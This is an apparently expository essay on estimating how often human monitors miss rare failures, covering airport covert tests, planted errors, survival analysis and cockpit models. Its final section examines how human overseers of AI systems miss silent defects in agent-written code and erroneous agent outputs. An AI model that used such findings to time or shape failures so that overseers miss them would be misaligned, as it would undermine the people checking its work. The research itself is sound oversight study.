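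The observed failure rate is 96%, with an exact confidence interval of 88% to 99%. The interval should be wider if the testers kept reusing the same few tricks, but sampling error is the smallest problem with this estimate.

The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress in *TSA* that his auditors had tested checkpoints as a whole and found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. The figure therefore isn't a miss rate for the people watching the X-ray screens, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* quotes it as the rate at which baggage screeners miss targets. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, described what were apparently the same tests as covering the software that looks for hidden objects in body scans. In one test that Fishel and colleagues describe, a tester set off a metal detector and the officers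 who patted him down failed to find a fake bomb taped to his back, a human error that didn't involve reading an X-ray.

The 2015 tests don't seem to have been unfairly hard for the screeners. According to Roth, ordinary auditors carried them out "without any special knowledge or training" at eight airports, with consistent results at every one. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration had described a different kind of tester, calling the agency's own "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

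The failure rate in a planted test depends on which items the testers choose and where they hide them. Suppose a checkpoint finds 90% of pistols in bags but only 5% of plastic devices taped to the body. Seventy tests with the device would produce about 67 failures, and 70 tests with pistols would produce about 7. To get a miss rate for real threats, the testers would need to know how often real attackers use each method. There are too few attackers to tell, and they would presumably look for a method that works. The worst result for any method is therefore more informative about attackers than an average over methods. A sample of ordinary mistakes would be the right test for passengers who forget what is in their pockets.

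The European covert tests show how strongly difficulty matters. The airport's quality-control staff graded each test for complexity. In the model that Buser and colleagues fitted, a screener with an average score on planted images would find a gun 82% of the time in the simplest tests and 35% of the time in the most complex, at the checkpoint and type of machine used as the baseline. (The staff graded the tests again after learning the results, so hindsight may have made missed items look harder.)

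Covert tests have the advantage of hardly changing the event frequency, because they are rare. The European airport ran about one for every 1,000 planted images. But such rare tests provide almost no information about individual screeners, who had about 2.5 tests each over four years in that analysis.

### Whether planting changes what people detect

Employers who plant errors often hope that doing so will keep people alert as well as measure their performance. If it does, the measured miss rate will be lower than the rate for the same work without planted errors. Chen and Howe tested the idea in 2016 as a possible replacement for double reading in breast screening. They had one person read each image instead of two, and used the time saved for *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. This raised the target frequency from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told the participants,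 mostly students, about the catch trials because radiologists would also have to know about them. Participants received feedback only on those trials.

In the first experiment people looked for a faint letter T in visual noise, and in the second for a fuzzy disc that stood for a malignant tumour. Only the ordinary images counted towards the results. In both experiments the catch-trial procedure probably increased detections, with odds of about 9 to 1 in its favour, which is weaker evidence than the usual 5% standard requires. In the second experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that clinics shouldn't try the procedure.

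The experiments don't isolate the effect of planting, because the two procedures also combined readings differently. With catch trials, a flag from the first reader stood if either of two further readers agreed with it. With double reading, a case that only one reader had flagged got one more opinion. The catch-trial rule was more lenient, which alone would have let through more hits and more false alarms. Each experiment also had only 14 first readers.

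Becker and colleagues kept everything else the same. Their student participants looked for a T among crooked Ls, with a target in 10% of displays and no feedback. In one block, the experimenters scattered 50 *probe trials* among the 250 real ones. Each probe contained a target, which was circled after the participant answered. Not counting the probes, participants found more of the targets in this block than in the block without them. Presenting the extra trials in a single burst, half of them with targets, worked about as well.

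In the next three experiments, people looked for two targets, a T and an O. Each appeared in 10% of the real displays, and adding probes raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. The miss rate for real targets fell from 32% to 24% in the third experiment, which had 32 participants, and from 31% to 26% in the fourth, which had 81. In the fourth experiment, even probes without feedback improved detection of the target that appeared in most of the probes.

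But the benefit depended on which target the probes contained. When every probe showed the same letter, people got much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. If anything, they got slightly worse, though the difference wasn't significant. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that people improved because they began each search with shapes that resembled the frequently planted target, and so were more likely to look at it. They didn't get better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. Chen and Howe mention a similar result from Wolfe's group, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of simulated bags didn't help people detect a gun that appeared in 1%.

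A reviewer who often sees planted errors in applicants' incomes will presumably check incomes first. He will be good at catching the planted errors and real errors of the same kind, but may be no better at catching a case of mistaken identity.

The two studies disagree about whether probes raise false alarms. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, false alarms didn't rise with probes and were below about 2%, too rare to calculate sensitivity. Chen and Howe's results suggest that the type of target explains the difference, since false alarms rose most clearly for fuzzy discs, which people easily confused with the background. A letter is hard to mistake once seen. If so, planting obvious errors will mainly affect where reviewers look, while planting doubtful ones will also make them flag sound decisions more often.

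None of these experiments closely matches the reviewer's situation. Becker and colleagues doubled an already high frequency, while planting 100 errors would multiply a very low one by eleven. In the phone game, detection kept falling as the frequency dropped well below 1%, which suggests that the effect on the reviewer could be larger than the 6 to 8 percentage points Becker and colleagues found.

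### When a planted-event rate applies to real failures

The miss rate for planted events is a fair estimate of the miss rate for real ones if monitors can't tell the two apart before deciding whether to flag them, and if the planted events match the real ones in kind and difficulty. Events also have to be as frequent during the measurement as in ordinary work, and a flag has to have the same consequences.

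Past errors are the obvious source of realistic test material, like the old mammograms slipped into the clinic's workload. But a collection of past errors contains only those that somebody caught, so easy ones are overrepresented. Adding errors found through audits or complaints makes it more representative. To check whether the planted errors are realistic, a tester can mix them with real ones and ask reviewers to tell them apart. If reviewers do better than chance, the planted errors are recognisably different from the real ones.

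An employer can satisfy the condition about frequency by planting events permanently, as many airports do. The frequency during measurement is then the normal frequency, and the measured rate describes the job as people actually do it, but only for the kinds of failure that the programme includes. An employer who wants to know how reviewers perform without planting can insert 10 errors a month instead of 100. This only doubles the frequency of errors, but collecting 100 events takes ten months.

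The consequences of a flag are harder to match between planted and real events. A screener who flags a planted bomb gets an instant message, while one who flags a real bomb may close the terminal. If pay depends on catching planted events and false alarms carry no penalty, people have a reason to flag more. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who are instantly told that no planted image was present may also assume the bag is safe, when a suspicious object that is not a planted image most needs a search. It seems safer to give the feedback only after staff have dealt with the bag.

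When these conditions fail, comparisons between people may still be valid. In *Individual differences*, 141 students searched for the same target at frequencies of 50% and 10%. Their average score, hits minus false alarms, dropped from 56% to 40%. But the two scores had a correlation of 0.67, so students who did well when targets were common tended to do well when they were rare. An employer could therefore use planted errors to decide who needs training, even if the measured miss rate may be inaccurate.

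An audit can partly check that miss rate. If the reviewer misses 30% of planted errors and the same rate holds for real ones, his 7 real catches imply that he missed about 3 real errors. A random audit of 1,000 passed decisions would then find two or more errors only about 3% of the time, so finding two would be good evidence that the planted errors were too easy. Finding none or one would prove little, because even if he had missed 10 real errors, the audit would find fewer than two of them about 74% of the time.

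## Getting more information from each event

Planting errors changes how often people encounter them, so a tester who wants failures to stay rare has to learn more from the few that occur. She can record how long each detection took and where the person monitoring the system was looking, and draw on what is already known about similar people and failures. These methods help only if certain assumptions hold, and those assumptions are hard to check with few events.

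### Detection time

Detection times give more information than a count of hits and misses. If the limit is one minute, a pilot who notices a failed instrument after 2 seconds and one who notices it after 50 both score a hit. But pilots who never respond have no detection time to record. Leaving them out makes the average detection time too short, and so does recording their times as 60 seconds, because they would have taken longer. *Survival analysis* instead treats a miss as a *censored* time, meaning that the tester knows only that detection would have taken more than 60 seconds.

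Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, show the calculation with 220 trials in which one person pressed a key to report which way an arrow pointed. They divide the time after the arrow appeared into bins of 40 milliseconds. The *hazard* in a bin is the number of responses in it divided by the number of trials still waiting for one. Between 400 and 440 milliseconds, for example, 134 trials were still waiting and 48 got a response, so the hazard was 36%. The share of trials still without a response at the end of bin *t* is

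*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ),

which is the miss rate for a cutoff at that moment:

| Cutoff | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 400 ms | 61% |
| 440 ms | 39% |
| 480 ms | 22% |
| 520 ms | 8% |
| 600 ms | 2% |

The same responses give a miss rate of 61% or 2%, depending on the response deadline. The sensible deadline is the moment when a failure begins to do harm, and the tester should set it before seeing the data.

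In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tied their cutoff to harm in this way. They analysed data from 19 people who supervised simulated automatic steering on a bend. The steering began to drift without warning, and participants took over by pulling a paddle. In about 14% of trials, the participant had not taken over when the 15-second trial ended, and they treated those times as censored.

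Every takeover came while the car was still in its lane, so counting late takeovers would have given only an upper bound on how often they happen. Mole and colleagues instead used the takeover times to estimate the rate, counting a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained before the car crossed the edge of the lane. If the car would leave its lane two seconds after the failure, their model predicts that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late, or 4.4% if the driver is also doing a memory task. They then added a second of delay, roughly as much as surprise slows drivers in planned handovers. With this delay, more than 75% of takeovers were too late in their two examples, a bend on a rural road and a bend on a motorway.

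These predictions depend on the tail of a bell curve, where there were hardly any observations. The model also implies that very slow drifts are no safer than moderate ones. Mole and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the censored trials, which hid how much the slowest responses varied.

Recording detection times makes a miss rate more precise only if the tester assumes a shape for the survival curve. Without that assumption, if she watches every event until the cutoff, the curve at that point is just the share missed. With the simplest shape, a constant hazard, recording times adds as much precision as running about 13% more events when the true miss rate is 30%, twice as many when it is 5%, and more than four times as many when it is 1%. The gain is largest for good monitors, who produce few misses to count. But a constant hazard implies that everyone would notice the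 failure eventually, and a pilot who has looked at a frozen gauge and judged it normal may never come to suspect it.

Times are also useful for comparing two displays. The log-rank test asks whether people who haven't yet detected the failure are more likely to do so at each moment with one display than with the other. If the better display multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout, 80% power takes these numbers of independent events:

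| Miss rate falls from | to | Events per condition, counting misses | Events per condition, using times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 121 | 98 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 | 245 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 | about 600 |

The constant factor is a strong assumption. A display might help people notice obvious failures a second sooner without helping them notice the ones they would have missed. The test could then be significant even though the miss rate hadn't changed. *Event-History Analysis for Psychological Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial, points out that comparing average times also hides when an effect begins and how it develops. Plotting both curves up to the cutoff is worthwhile before relying on either test.

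Sometimes observation stops before the cutoff, for example because an alarm sounds or a colleague points out the fault. Survival analysis can still use these cases if the people affected would have gone on to notice the failure at the same rate as those still being watched. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) shows how doubtful this kind of assumption can be. It measures how long the conflict lasted in 2,031 cases where drivers switched off driver assistance while closing on the vehicle ahead. The conflict visibly ended in only 1,021 of them. In 772 others, the recording lost the vehicle ahead. That vehicle may have turned off, ending the danger, or the sensor may just have stopped detecting it. Alarms raise the same problem because they tend to sound when a failure has become severe, which is also when the monitor was about to notice it.

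Records from real operation can have a worse defect, which is that they omit failures nobody has discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies failures in one AI agent system that went unnoticed while every indicator was green, and measures how long each took to come to light. Failures that were still hidden when the study ended are absent from the data. The paper calls the times right-censored, but *truncated* would be more accurate, because censored cases are included in the analysis as not yet detected, and here nobody knows how many failures are missing. Survival analysis can't account for the missing failures without further assumptions, so a log of discovered failures makes detection look faster than it is.

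### Gaze and checking

Failures are rare, but monitors look at things all day. An eye tracker can record where a pilot looks in every minute of normal flight, and ordinary software can log whether a reviewer opened the document behind a decision. To get from checking to misses, let *q* be the share of failures that the monitor checks in time and *m* the share of checked failures that he misses anyway. If he can't catch a failure without checking it, then

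miss rate = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *m*.

Suppose the reviewer opened the document for 8,000 of his 10,000 decisions, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. He missed the 2 errors in documents he never opened and 1 of the other 8, for a total of 3 misses. If he opens documents as often for wrong decisions as for sound ones, *q* can be estimated from the log as 80%, to within one percentage point. But *m* is estimated from only the 8 wrong decisions where he opened the document, and its Wilson interval is 2% to 47%. Together they give a miss rate between about 22% and 58%, compared with 11% to 60% from the misses alone. The log raises the lower bound because he can't catch errors in documents he doesn't open, but it barely changes the upper bound.

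People often look straight at something and fail to notice it, such as a typo in a paper or a cyclist at a junction. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) call these "looked but failed to see" errors and argue that they are a by-product of processes that serve people well most of the time. People may also see a failure and not act on it, like drivers on a test track who crashed into an object they were looking at.

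Comparing displays by how often people check takes far fewer decisions than comparing them by miss rate, but it can mislead if *m*, the miss rate among opened documents, also changes. Suppose a new screen raises the share of documents opened from 80% to 90%. About 200 independent decisions per condition would show this, a little over three hours' work. If *m* stays at 12.5%, the overall miss rate drops from 30% to 21%, and showing that directly would take about 390 critical events per condition, or 390,000 decisions. However, *m* could rise if reviewers know that their manager counts opened documents, because they can open documents without reading them.

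So the tester has to show, with real or planted failures, that checking leads to detection and does so about equally with both screens. Panis and colleagues note that a survival analysis can include gaze as a predictor that changes from moment to moment. The tester can then estimate how much the hazard of a report rises once a person looks at the failure. If it barely rises, getting people to look more often won't help much.

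### Estimates for individuals and kinds of failure

Ten events reveal little about one reviewer, but his colleagues' results show what miss rates are common in the job. A *hierarchical model* estimates each person's miss rate together with the spread of miss rates across the group, and it draws each estimate towards the group's average. People with few events are drawn furthest. In a simple version, someone who misses *k* of *n* events gets the estimate

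(*k* + *A* × *g*)/(*n* + *A*), where *A* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*.

Here *g* is the group's average miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between two outcomes from the same person, the same quantity that sets the design effect. With *ρ* = 0.2, *A* is 4, as if everyone had already met 4 events and missed them at the average rate. With an average of 30%, the estimates are:

| Record | Observed rate | Estimate if *ρ* = 0.2 | Estimate if *ρ* = 0.05 |
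|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 missed | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| 0 of 10 missed | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| 6 of 10 missed | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 30 of 50 missed | 60% | 58% | 52% |

If *g* and *ρ* are known and *ρ* is 0.2, this reduces the typical error of an individual estimate from 29 points to 17 with two events per person, and from 13 to 11 with ten. It doesn't make the group's average any more certain.

The tester has to estimate *ρ* too, and with few people the estimate may be badly wrong. Mole and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to their drivers' takeover timing. They attributed about 61% of the variability to differences between responses by the same driver, and about 35% to differences between drivers. They warn that with a sample as small as theirs, estimates of the differences between people can be too low or depend on the model's starting assumptions, although varying those assumptions didn't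 change the proportions much.

Kinds of failure can be pooled in the same way, but pooling can give a misleading estimate for a kind that differs from the rest. Suppose the display doesn't show one rare kind, so everyone misses it. After two misses, a model with the same settings (*g* = 30%, *A* = 4) would put its miss rate at 53%, when the true rate is 100%. The estimate is too low because the model is built on the assumption that nothing sets this kind apart from the others. If the tester knows that a failure is invisible on the display, she should include that in the model or estimate that kind separately.

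### Starting from earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis can also use evidence from other studies through an *informative prior*. For a miss rate, the prior is easiest to express as a number of imaginary events. Pilots in the meta-analysis of simulator studies missed 32% of unexpected events on average. A prior worth 10 events at that rate contributes 3.2 misses and 6.8 catches. If a new group of pilots then catches all of 5 independent events, the estimated miss rate is 3.2/15, or about 21%, whereas the raw count gives zero.

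The 95% interval around that estimate is about 5% to 44%. The Wilson interval from the 5 events alone is 0% to 43%, so the prior hardly changes the upper limit, but it does give a reason to doubt that the miss rate is close to zero.

The answer depends on which earlier events the tester considers similar. The same meta-analysis offers several candidates:

| Starting point, worth 10 events | Miss rate | Estimate after 0 misses in 5 |
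|---|---|---|
| Events while taxiing | 20% | 13% |
| All events | 32% | 21% |
| First failures | 48% | 32% |
| First failures outside the window, with a highway-in-the-sky display | 55% | 37% |

The prior's weight matters as much as its rate. With a rate of 32%, a weight of 2 events gives an estimate of 9%, and a weight of 50 gives 29%. The meta-analysis contains far more than 10 events, but counting them all would treat its studies as if they had tested the new cockpit. A weight of 10 events seems fair because it allows for miss rates from about 9% to 62%, a little wider than the range in the table.

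A manufacturer that wants a display approved can abuse this freedom. It could choose a prior miss rate of 5%, give it the weight of 50 events, watch pilots miss 3 of 5 failures, and still report an estimate of 10%. The best protection is to make the tester fix the prior before the data come in, state it as a number of events, and say where those events came from. The tester should also report the result with a sceptical prior and with no prior, to show whether the conclusion depends on the original one.

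### A computer model of noticing

For a cockpit that nobody has built yet, there are no events at all. NASA funded work on a simulation called N-SEEV to predict miss rates in such cases. The letters stand for noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value. A simulated eye moves around the cockpit, and four things determine how strongly each area attracts it:

attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value, each with its own weight.

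Salience is how much an area stands out, effort grows with the distance the eye has to travel to reach it, and expectancy reflects how often something changes there. Value is the importance of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. The modeller then makes an event appear, such as a grey circle outside the window, and waits for the eye to land on it.

In the version that Wickens and colleagues tested against their meta-analysis, the eye makes two fixations a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye hasn't reached it after 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. They ran each condition 1,000 times to get a distribution of noticing times. The predicted miss rate is the share of runs beyond the cutoff. They set the event's expectancy to 0 for a first failure and 0.2 for a later one.

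*N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) describes the model's output as the number of eye movements needed to fixate an event. The model thus equates looking at an event with noticing it, and leaves out people who look at the event without noticing it.

The cutoff has a large effect on the miss rate. As a simplification, suppose each fixation has the same 7.3% chance of landing on the event. The miss rate after 15 fixations is then 0.927¹⁵, or 32%. It would be 47% with a cutoff of 5 seconds and 22% with a cutoff of 10 seconds.

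Wickens and colleagues compared predicted and observed miss rates in six conditions, in three pairs: events outside or inside the cockpit, first or later failures, and flights with or without the highway display. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7. The researchers conclude that a model developed on independent data successfully predicted variation in miss rates.

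That claim is too strong for six data points. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and p is about 0.10. These figures treat the six conditions as separate, but two of them seem to use the same later events outside the window, one to compare locations and the other to compare first and later failures. A cruder forecast, guessing the average of the six observed rates reported in the meta-analysis (37.5%) every time, also does fairly well. It comes within 18 percentage points of the observed rate in every condition and within 7 in two.

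The data were also not fully independent. Wickens and colleagues admit that there was "no firm basis" for the 7.5-second cutoff except that it fitted an earlier experiment best and gave the best correlation with the meta-analysis itself. They also adjusted several settings to represent each condition, such as raising the value of the outside view from 0.3 to 0.5 for flights without the highway display. They had reasons for these choices, but in a fair test they would have fixed everything in advance and predicted miss rates they hadn't seen.

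The model did worst on the comparison that matters most for rare failures, between first and later failures. Outside the window, the observed gap was 27 points, while the model predicted about 10. The uneven use of the highway display may explain part of the discrepancy. Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, so that lowering expectancy from 0.2 to 0 doesn't capture the difference.

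They then predicted miss rates for future cockpits. For a single pilot who has to monitor a traffic display, the model predicted a 52% miss rate for a first event outside the window, rising to 83% if the pilot is also dealing with an engine failure. The ranking is plausible and could help designers decide which procedures to test first with real pilots, as Wickens and colleagues also recommend. The percentages are much less certain. A tester could use such a prediction as a prior, but it can be off by 14 points even in conditions that helped to set the cutoff, so treating it as worth 10 events would probably be generous.

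## Testing human oversight of AI systems

Many organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, read scans or write software, and rely on people to catch the errors. Testing how well they do this involves all the difficulties described so far. AI makes the testing harder still, because the systems keep getting more reliable and each new version may fail in different ways.

### Oversight as signal detection

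*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task in which wrong or unfair outputs are the signals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a broader framework on the same idea. In this framework, overseers gather evidence from cues, such as a broken rule or a low confidence score, until they have enough to step in. They can fail because a cue never reaches them or because they overlook or misread it. They also need the authority and the means to intervene.

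Gaube and colleagues mention that cues vary in frequency and that prior beliefs affect how people interpret them. But they don't say in the main text how often failures should occur in a test of overseers, or how many the test needs.

The best criterion depends on how often errors occur. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as many correct final decisions as possible. If half of the outputs are wrong, her best criterion is neutral, and she catches 84% of the errors. With the best criterion for each frequency, she catches 46% of the errors if 10% of outputs are wrong, 10% if 1% are wrong, and fewer than 1% at the reviewer's frequency of 0.1%. An employer who rewards accuracy is therefore asking monitors to flag almost nothing as the AI improves. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a frequency of 1% is neutral again, and the monitor catches 84%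 of the errors but also flags 16% of the sound outputs.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of people who take advice from an AI. A neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and the person should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate. (Its scale is the reverse of *c* here, so negative values mean a tendency to accept.) *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that studies of AI assistance often report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

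Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that only requires detecting errors from the more demanding goal of *synergy*, where person and AI together do better than either alone. When errors are rare, synergy depends heavily on false alarms. If the reviewer's flags overrule the system, he corrects 7 errors in 10,000 decisions. If he also wrongly overruled more than 7 of the 9,990 correct decisions, there would be more errors than the AI made alone. By the rule of three, he would need to review about 4,300 correct decisions without a false alarm to show that his false alarm rate is below that limit. He checks that many in under two weeks, so this half of the test is fairly easy to run.

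### Why better AI makes its overseers harder to test

Catching 59 failures without a miss is enough to show a miss rate below 5%. The time it takes to encounter 59 failures depends on how often the AI fails and how long each output takes to check:

| Failure frequency | Outputs with 59 failures on average | At 1 minute each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,900 | 2½ weeks | 6 months |
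| 1 in 1,000 | 59,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 590,000 | 5 years | 49 years |

Each tenfold drop in the AI's failure rate multiplies the work by ten. An experiment described below suggests that checking even a short piece of AI-written code can realistically take ten minutes.

If the goal is to limit how many failures get through, the number of outputs needed to test a monitor stays roughly the same as the AI improves, because the monitor can miss a larger share of failures when they are rarer. Suppose an employer will accept one undetected failure in 20,000 outputs. If the AI fails once in 100 outputs, the monitor must miss fewer than 0.5% of failures, and showing that takes 598 failures, or about 60,000 outputs. If the AI fails once in 10,000 outputs, the monitor must miss fewer than 50% of failures, and showing that takes only 5 failures, or about 50,000 outputs.

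This is somewhat reassuring for an employer whose AI keeps failing at the same rate. But oversight is also supposed to protect against AI that gets worse. Gaube and colleagues mention systems that degrade over time and attackers who manipulate them. If failures became ten times as common and the monitor still missed half of them, one output in 2,000 would be an undetected failure. An employer who wants protection against such a change has to know the miss rate itself, and needs the numbers in the table.

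### People checking an AI's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly everything needed to interpret a miss rate. Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate programmers, were asked to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code failed an automated check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect that passed the check. For example, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

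The experiment had two rounds of three tasks, with one silent defect in each. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The table counts a silent defect as missed if the participant didn't fix it. (Two participants lacked a usable result for their last task, which for one of them was a silent defect.)

| | People | Silent defects per person | Share of outputs wrong | Silent defects missed | 95% interval |
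|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing results | 36 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 26 of 36 (72%) | 56–84% |
| After seeing results | 35 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 17 of 35 (49%) | 33–64% |
| Both rounds | 36 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 43 of 71 (61%) | 49–71% |

The correlation between a person's two outcomes hardly affects the last interval. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, which implies that six fixed both and 13 missed both. After allowing for the improvement between rounds, the correlation is only about 0.1.

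The choice of defects is a bigger source of uncertainty. People missed 25% of the silent defects in the easiest task (interval 9% to 53%) and 92% in the hardest (65% to 99%), with about 12 people facing each. The two intervals don't overlap. As a measure of how well people find silent coding errors in general, the experiment is closer to a sample of six tasks than to a sample of 71.

Signal detection explains few of these misses. In 34 of the 43, the participant never ran a test or found other evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't understand what it meant. In four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A d′ calculated from these results would mostly measure whether participants looked in the right place, and telling participants to flag more readily wouldn't have helped those who had no reason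 to suspect a defect.

The results also show that other measures can be misleading substitutes for a miss rate. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory automated check, so nearly everyone would have looked diligent in an activity log. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

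### Studies that don't give a miss rate

Some other studies of people supervising AI agents report errors in a form that can't be converted into a miss rate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that operates a web browser. When they asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

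In 10 of the 12 attempts, the agent made an error and the person missed it. If the agent went wrong in all 12 attempts, people missed 10 of 12 errors, or 83%. If it went wrong only in those 10, they missed every error. For a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one of nine attempts ended wrong, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 11% to 100%, even before accounting for sampling error. To narrow this range, the experimenters would need to count the errors that people caught and corrected.

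Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a new interface with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Even if everyone used both interfaces, a study with 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only when the average improvement is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of individual improvements.

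In three experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that some of the agents made. Other agents in the team were also catching errors, so these percentages don't measure how well a person detects errors as the final check. Nobody planted the errors, so any that everyone overlooked would be missing from the count.

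### What carries over to rare failures

The miss rate of 61% comes from a test in which two thirds of the outputs were wrong. The same people would probably miss more of these defects if the defects were rare. If rarity multiplied the odds of a miss by between 1.2 and 5.7, as it did in the search, mammogram and driving experiments, the miss rate would be between 65% and 90%. None of those experiments involved code, so this range only illustrates how much frequency could matter.

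Some direct evidence suggests that frequent failures keep people alert. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between (p = 0.046). (The published overall rate and one of the p-values fit 13 of 24 better than 12.) In a job where one output in 1,000 is wrong, failures rarely come one right after another, so the second figure is closer to working conditions. But it comes from only six people, and the researchers rightly call it suggestive.

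Thorough checking also takes a lot of time when failures are rare. If careful checking takes five extra minutes per output and one output in 10,000 is wrong, a monitor spends about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, for each failure she has a chance to catch. In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking an AI closely at first and then stopping once it seemed to do a good job. Most misses in the experiment happened because people didn't run a test that would have revealed the failure, so the miss rate could rise a lot if people tested less.

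The 61% figure is a plausible lower bound only for people similar to the participants doing similar work. Beginners missed 83% of the silent defects and advanced programmers missed 43%, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. An experienced engineer responsible for a payment system might do much better, even with rare failures. The finding that people can miss silent defects while actively checking seems safer to apply to other settings than any of the percentages.

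*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A test in which reviewers give their own judgement first would therefore probably underestimate the miss rate in a job where they see the AI's answer first.

### New versions, different failures

An update that improves an AI can raise the reviewer's miss rate, even if the reviewer hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and the AI makes 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors in 100,000 outputs. The reviewer misses 22% of the errors. An update then cuts the obvious errors from 80 to 8 but leaves all 20 subtle ones. The reviewer now misses about 15 of the remaining 28, or 53%. Fewer errors get through than before, but the old miss rate is now far too low.

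A tester who has measured the miss rate separately for each kind of failure can recalculate the overall rate for the new mixture of failures. She needs a sample of the new version's failures to estimate how common each kind has become, and the method doesn't work for kinds that the old version never produced.

The kinds can be numerous and uneven. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where things first went wrong in 95 failed runs of systems made up of several AI agents. The fault began during planning in 24 runs, while the agents were carrying out an action in 34, and while they were trying to recover from an earlier problem in only 4. At that rate, collecting 29 recovery faults, enough to show a miss rate below 10%, would take about 690 failed runs. (An AI model did the classification, so the exact counts deserve some caution.)

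Old failures can also come from a defect that no longer exists. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A single software fix might remove this failure, which would make up nearly half of a test set built from those runs.

Testers need fresh failures from each version of an AI system, and may not have time to collect them. If the AI fails once in 10,000 outputs and a new version arrives every three months, about 20 full-time reviewers, each spending one minute per output, would have to work until the next update to see 59 failures. A tester with fewer reviewers could use results from the previous version as a prior, but should give them the weight of only a few failures unless the two versions fail in similar ways.

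### When people disagree about what is wrong

Every miss rate so far has assumed that someone knows which outputs were wrong, which is often debatable with AI output. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people ask an AI for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, they counted 5 of 10 attempts as wrong. Another three returned reasonable lists by an unexpected route but left out some recipes, so a stricter judge would have counted eight. Participants' standards also changed as they worked, and one noticed an error but considered it acceptable.

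People may also judge an AI by a standard that its designers never set. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked participants to rate an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. She told them that it only had to detect people and couldn't judge danger, but their ratings depended more on where people stood relative to the tracks than on any other factor she varied. A monitor who thinks this way might report the AI's failure to highlight a person on the rails but ignore the same failure for someone on the platform. A tester who counts both as failures would record that the monitor missed the second one, even if he thought it was sensible to ignore it.

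For agents that take many steps, people can also disagree about when the failure happened. Wang and colleagues compared their results with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 runs, the fault that Wang's team identified began before the labelled mistake. If a person has to approve each action, the tester must decide whether approving the step where the fault began already counts as a miss.

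Errors by the experts who label the outputs distort the measured detection rate most when failures are rare. Suppose an expert labels all 10,000 decisions that a reviewer checked. The expert recognises the 10 wrong ones but also labels one in 1,000 of the sound ones as wrong, which adds about 10 false failures. If the reviewer caught 7 of the real failures and correctly passed all the sound decisions that the expert mislabelled, his measured detection rate falls from 70% (7 of 10) to 35% (7 of 20).

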